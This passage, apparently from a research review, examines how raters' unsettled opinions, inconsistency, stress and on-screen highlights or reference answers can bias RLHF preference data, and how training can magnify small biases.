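People selected for their strong views switched answers nearly as often as people judging subjects they barely knew. The two experiments used different AI models, so the small difference between their results means little. Both experiments show that a persuasive argument can outweigh a person's prior belief. A highlight contains no argument, so it may be much less persuasive.

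### Ratings without a settled opinion

These studies treat a person's first answer as a belief, but people also answer when they have no opinion. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in two public annotation datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person had rated very similar items more than once. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a request is. Both use scales of about 100 points.

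In PRISM, 20% of these repeated ratings differed by 15 points or more, and in PluriHarms 36% did. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the first rater as having no opinion. They think the second constructed an opinion each time, perhaps seeing the reply as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

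They classified 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different ratings to the same exchange, and judged that 57% were non-attitudes. That figure covers only inconsistent cases, so it doesn't mean that most ratings lack an opinion behind them. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is plainly better than another.

In PluriHarms, small changes in wording sometimes changed harm ratings greatly. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and rated nearly the same request, phrased differently, at 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, while 17% differed by more than 30. With only three pairs, one unusual pair could greatly change these percentages.

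The more inconsistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the others, which is why removing them flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. But someone who rates almost every request close to 100 can hardly be inconsistent, so the filter may partly have selected severe raters instead of raters with firm opinions. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not which set of verdicts is better.

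The analysis of PRISM and PluriHarms covered only repeated items and changes in wording, so it can't show whether raters would construct their opinions partly from highlights.

Working conditions might also change how people rate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional comfort. The paper proposes a way to audit preference data for this bias and makes five testable predictions, but doesn't report an effect. One prediction is that the preference for comfort grows as raters see more distressing material. Testing it would require records that only the companies and their contractors hold.

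The paper's arithmetic is useful whatever the source of a bias. If a share f of judgements shifts by δ towards one kind of response, the average preference shifts by f × δ, however many raters there are. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, a preference that should be 50% becomes 53%. A reward model that fits the 53% exactly will score the favoured response 0.12 higher, since ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12.

Training can magnify that small difference. In the idealised version of RLHF that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, training multiplies the odds that the model produces the favoured response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. These values are illustrative, but the same calculation would apply if highlights moved a fifth of judgements by 15 percentage points.

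### What raters see on the screen

Highlights can distort training data only if raters see them. Published descriptions of rating interfaces mention several kinds of highlight, but most are not produced by feature attribution. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes comparing two outputs as the traditional way to collect feedback for RLHF. It also presents a research interface that splits each output into separate claims. When the rater hovers over a claim, highlights appear to make the differences between outputs easier to find. These highlights do not show what influenced the model.

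In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), the raters do the highlighting themselves. They are told to first read the question and think about what they would want from an answer, so they begin with an expectation of what a good response contains, even if they don't know the correct answer. They then highlight the parts they like in two responses in green and the parts they dislike in red, and choose the better response.

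Other projects show raters a machine's suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared annotators who worked alone with annotators who saw labels suggested by a GPT model. In one condition, the interface had already highlighted the suggested label for each question. These highlights marked answer options, not words in the text.

Some interfaces also give raters a belief before they grade. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), which concerns AI advice on hospital patients, raters see a reference response written by an AI that had been given information about what later happened to the patient. They also see a warning that this response is AI-generated and only for reference. A rater who was unsure about the case now has an answer in mind before grading. The interface for grading single responses hides which model wrote the response. This should limit beliefs about that particular model, but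 not beliefs about AI in general.

In that interface, raters must also approve or reject each grading criterion before they see the response, so they decide what matters before the model's answer can influence them. They can revise the criteria afterwards.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* gives raters reference notes and model-written analysis so that they rely on accurate information instead of intuition. These could replace a weak prior belief with a better one, but the analysis could also pass on the mistakes of the model whose answers the raters are judging.

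Tools that can show raters attribution highlights already exist. Argilla, an annotation tool, lets users attach scores from integrated gradients or a Shapley-value method to the texts that annotators label, according to its documentation. In Argilla's *Bias and Ethics* tutorial, blue marks words that push a classifier towards its predicted label, and red marks words that could push it towards a different one. Researchers have shown similar highlights to bilingual annotators in experiments.

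In the Argilla examples, a classifier assigns a label to a text. Highlights for a written answer would need further choices, such as whether the model's own earlier words can receive a score. The documentation shows that a developer could give raters attribution highlights, but none of these sources describes a production project that does so when collecting grades for training or oversight. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that public information about how companies organise annotation work is incomplete, so such a project could exist without being publicly described.
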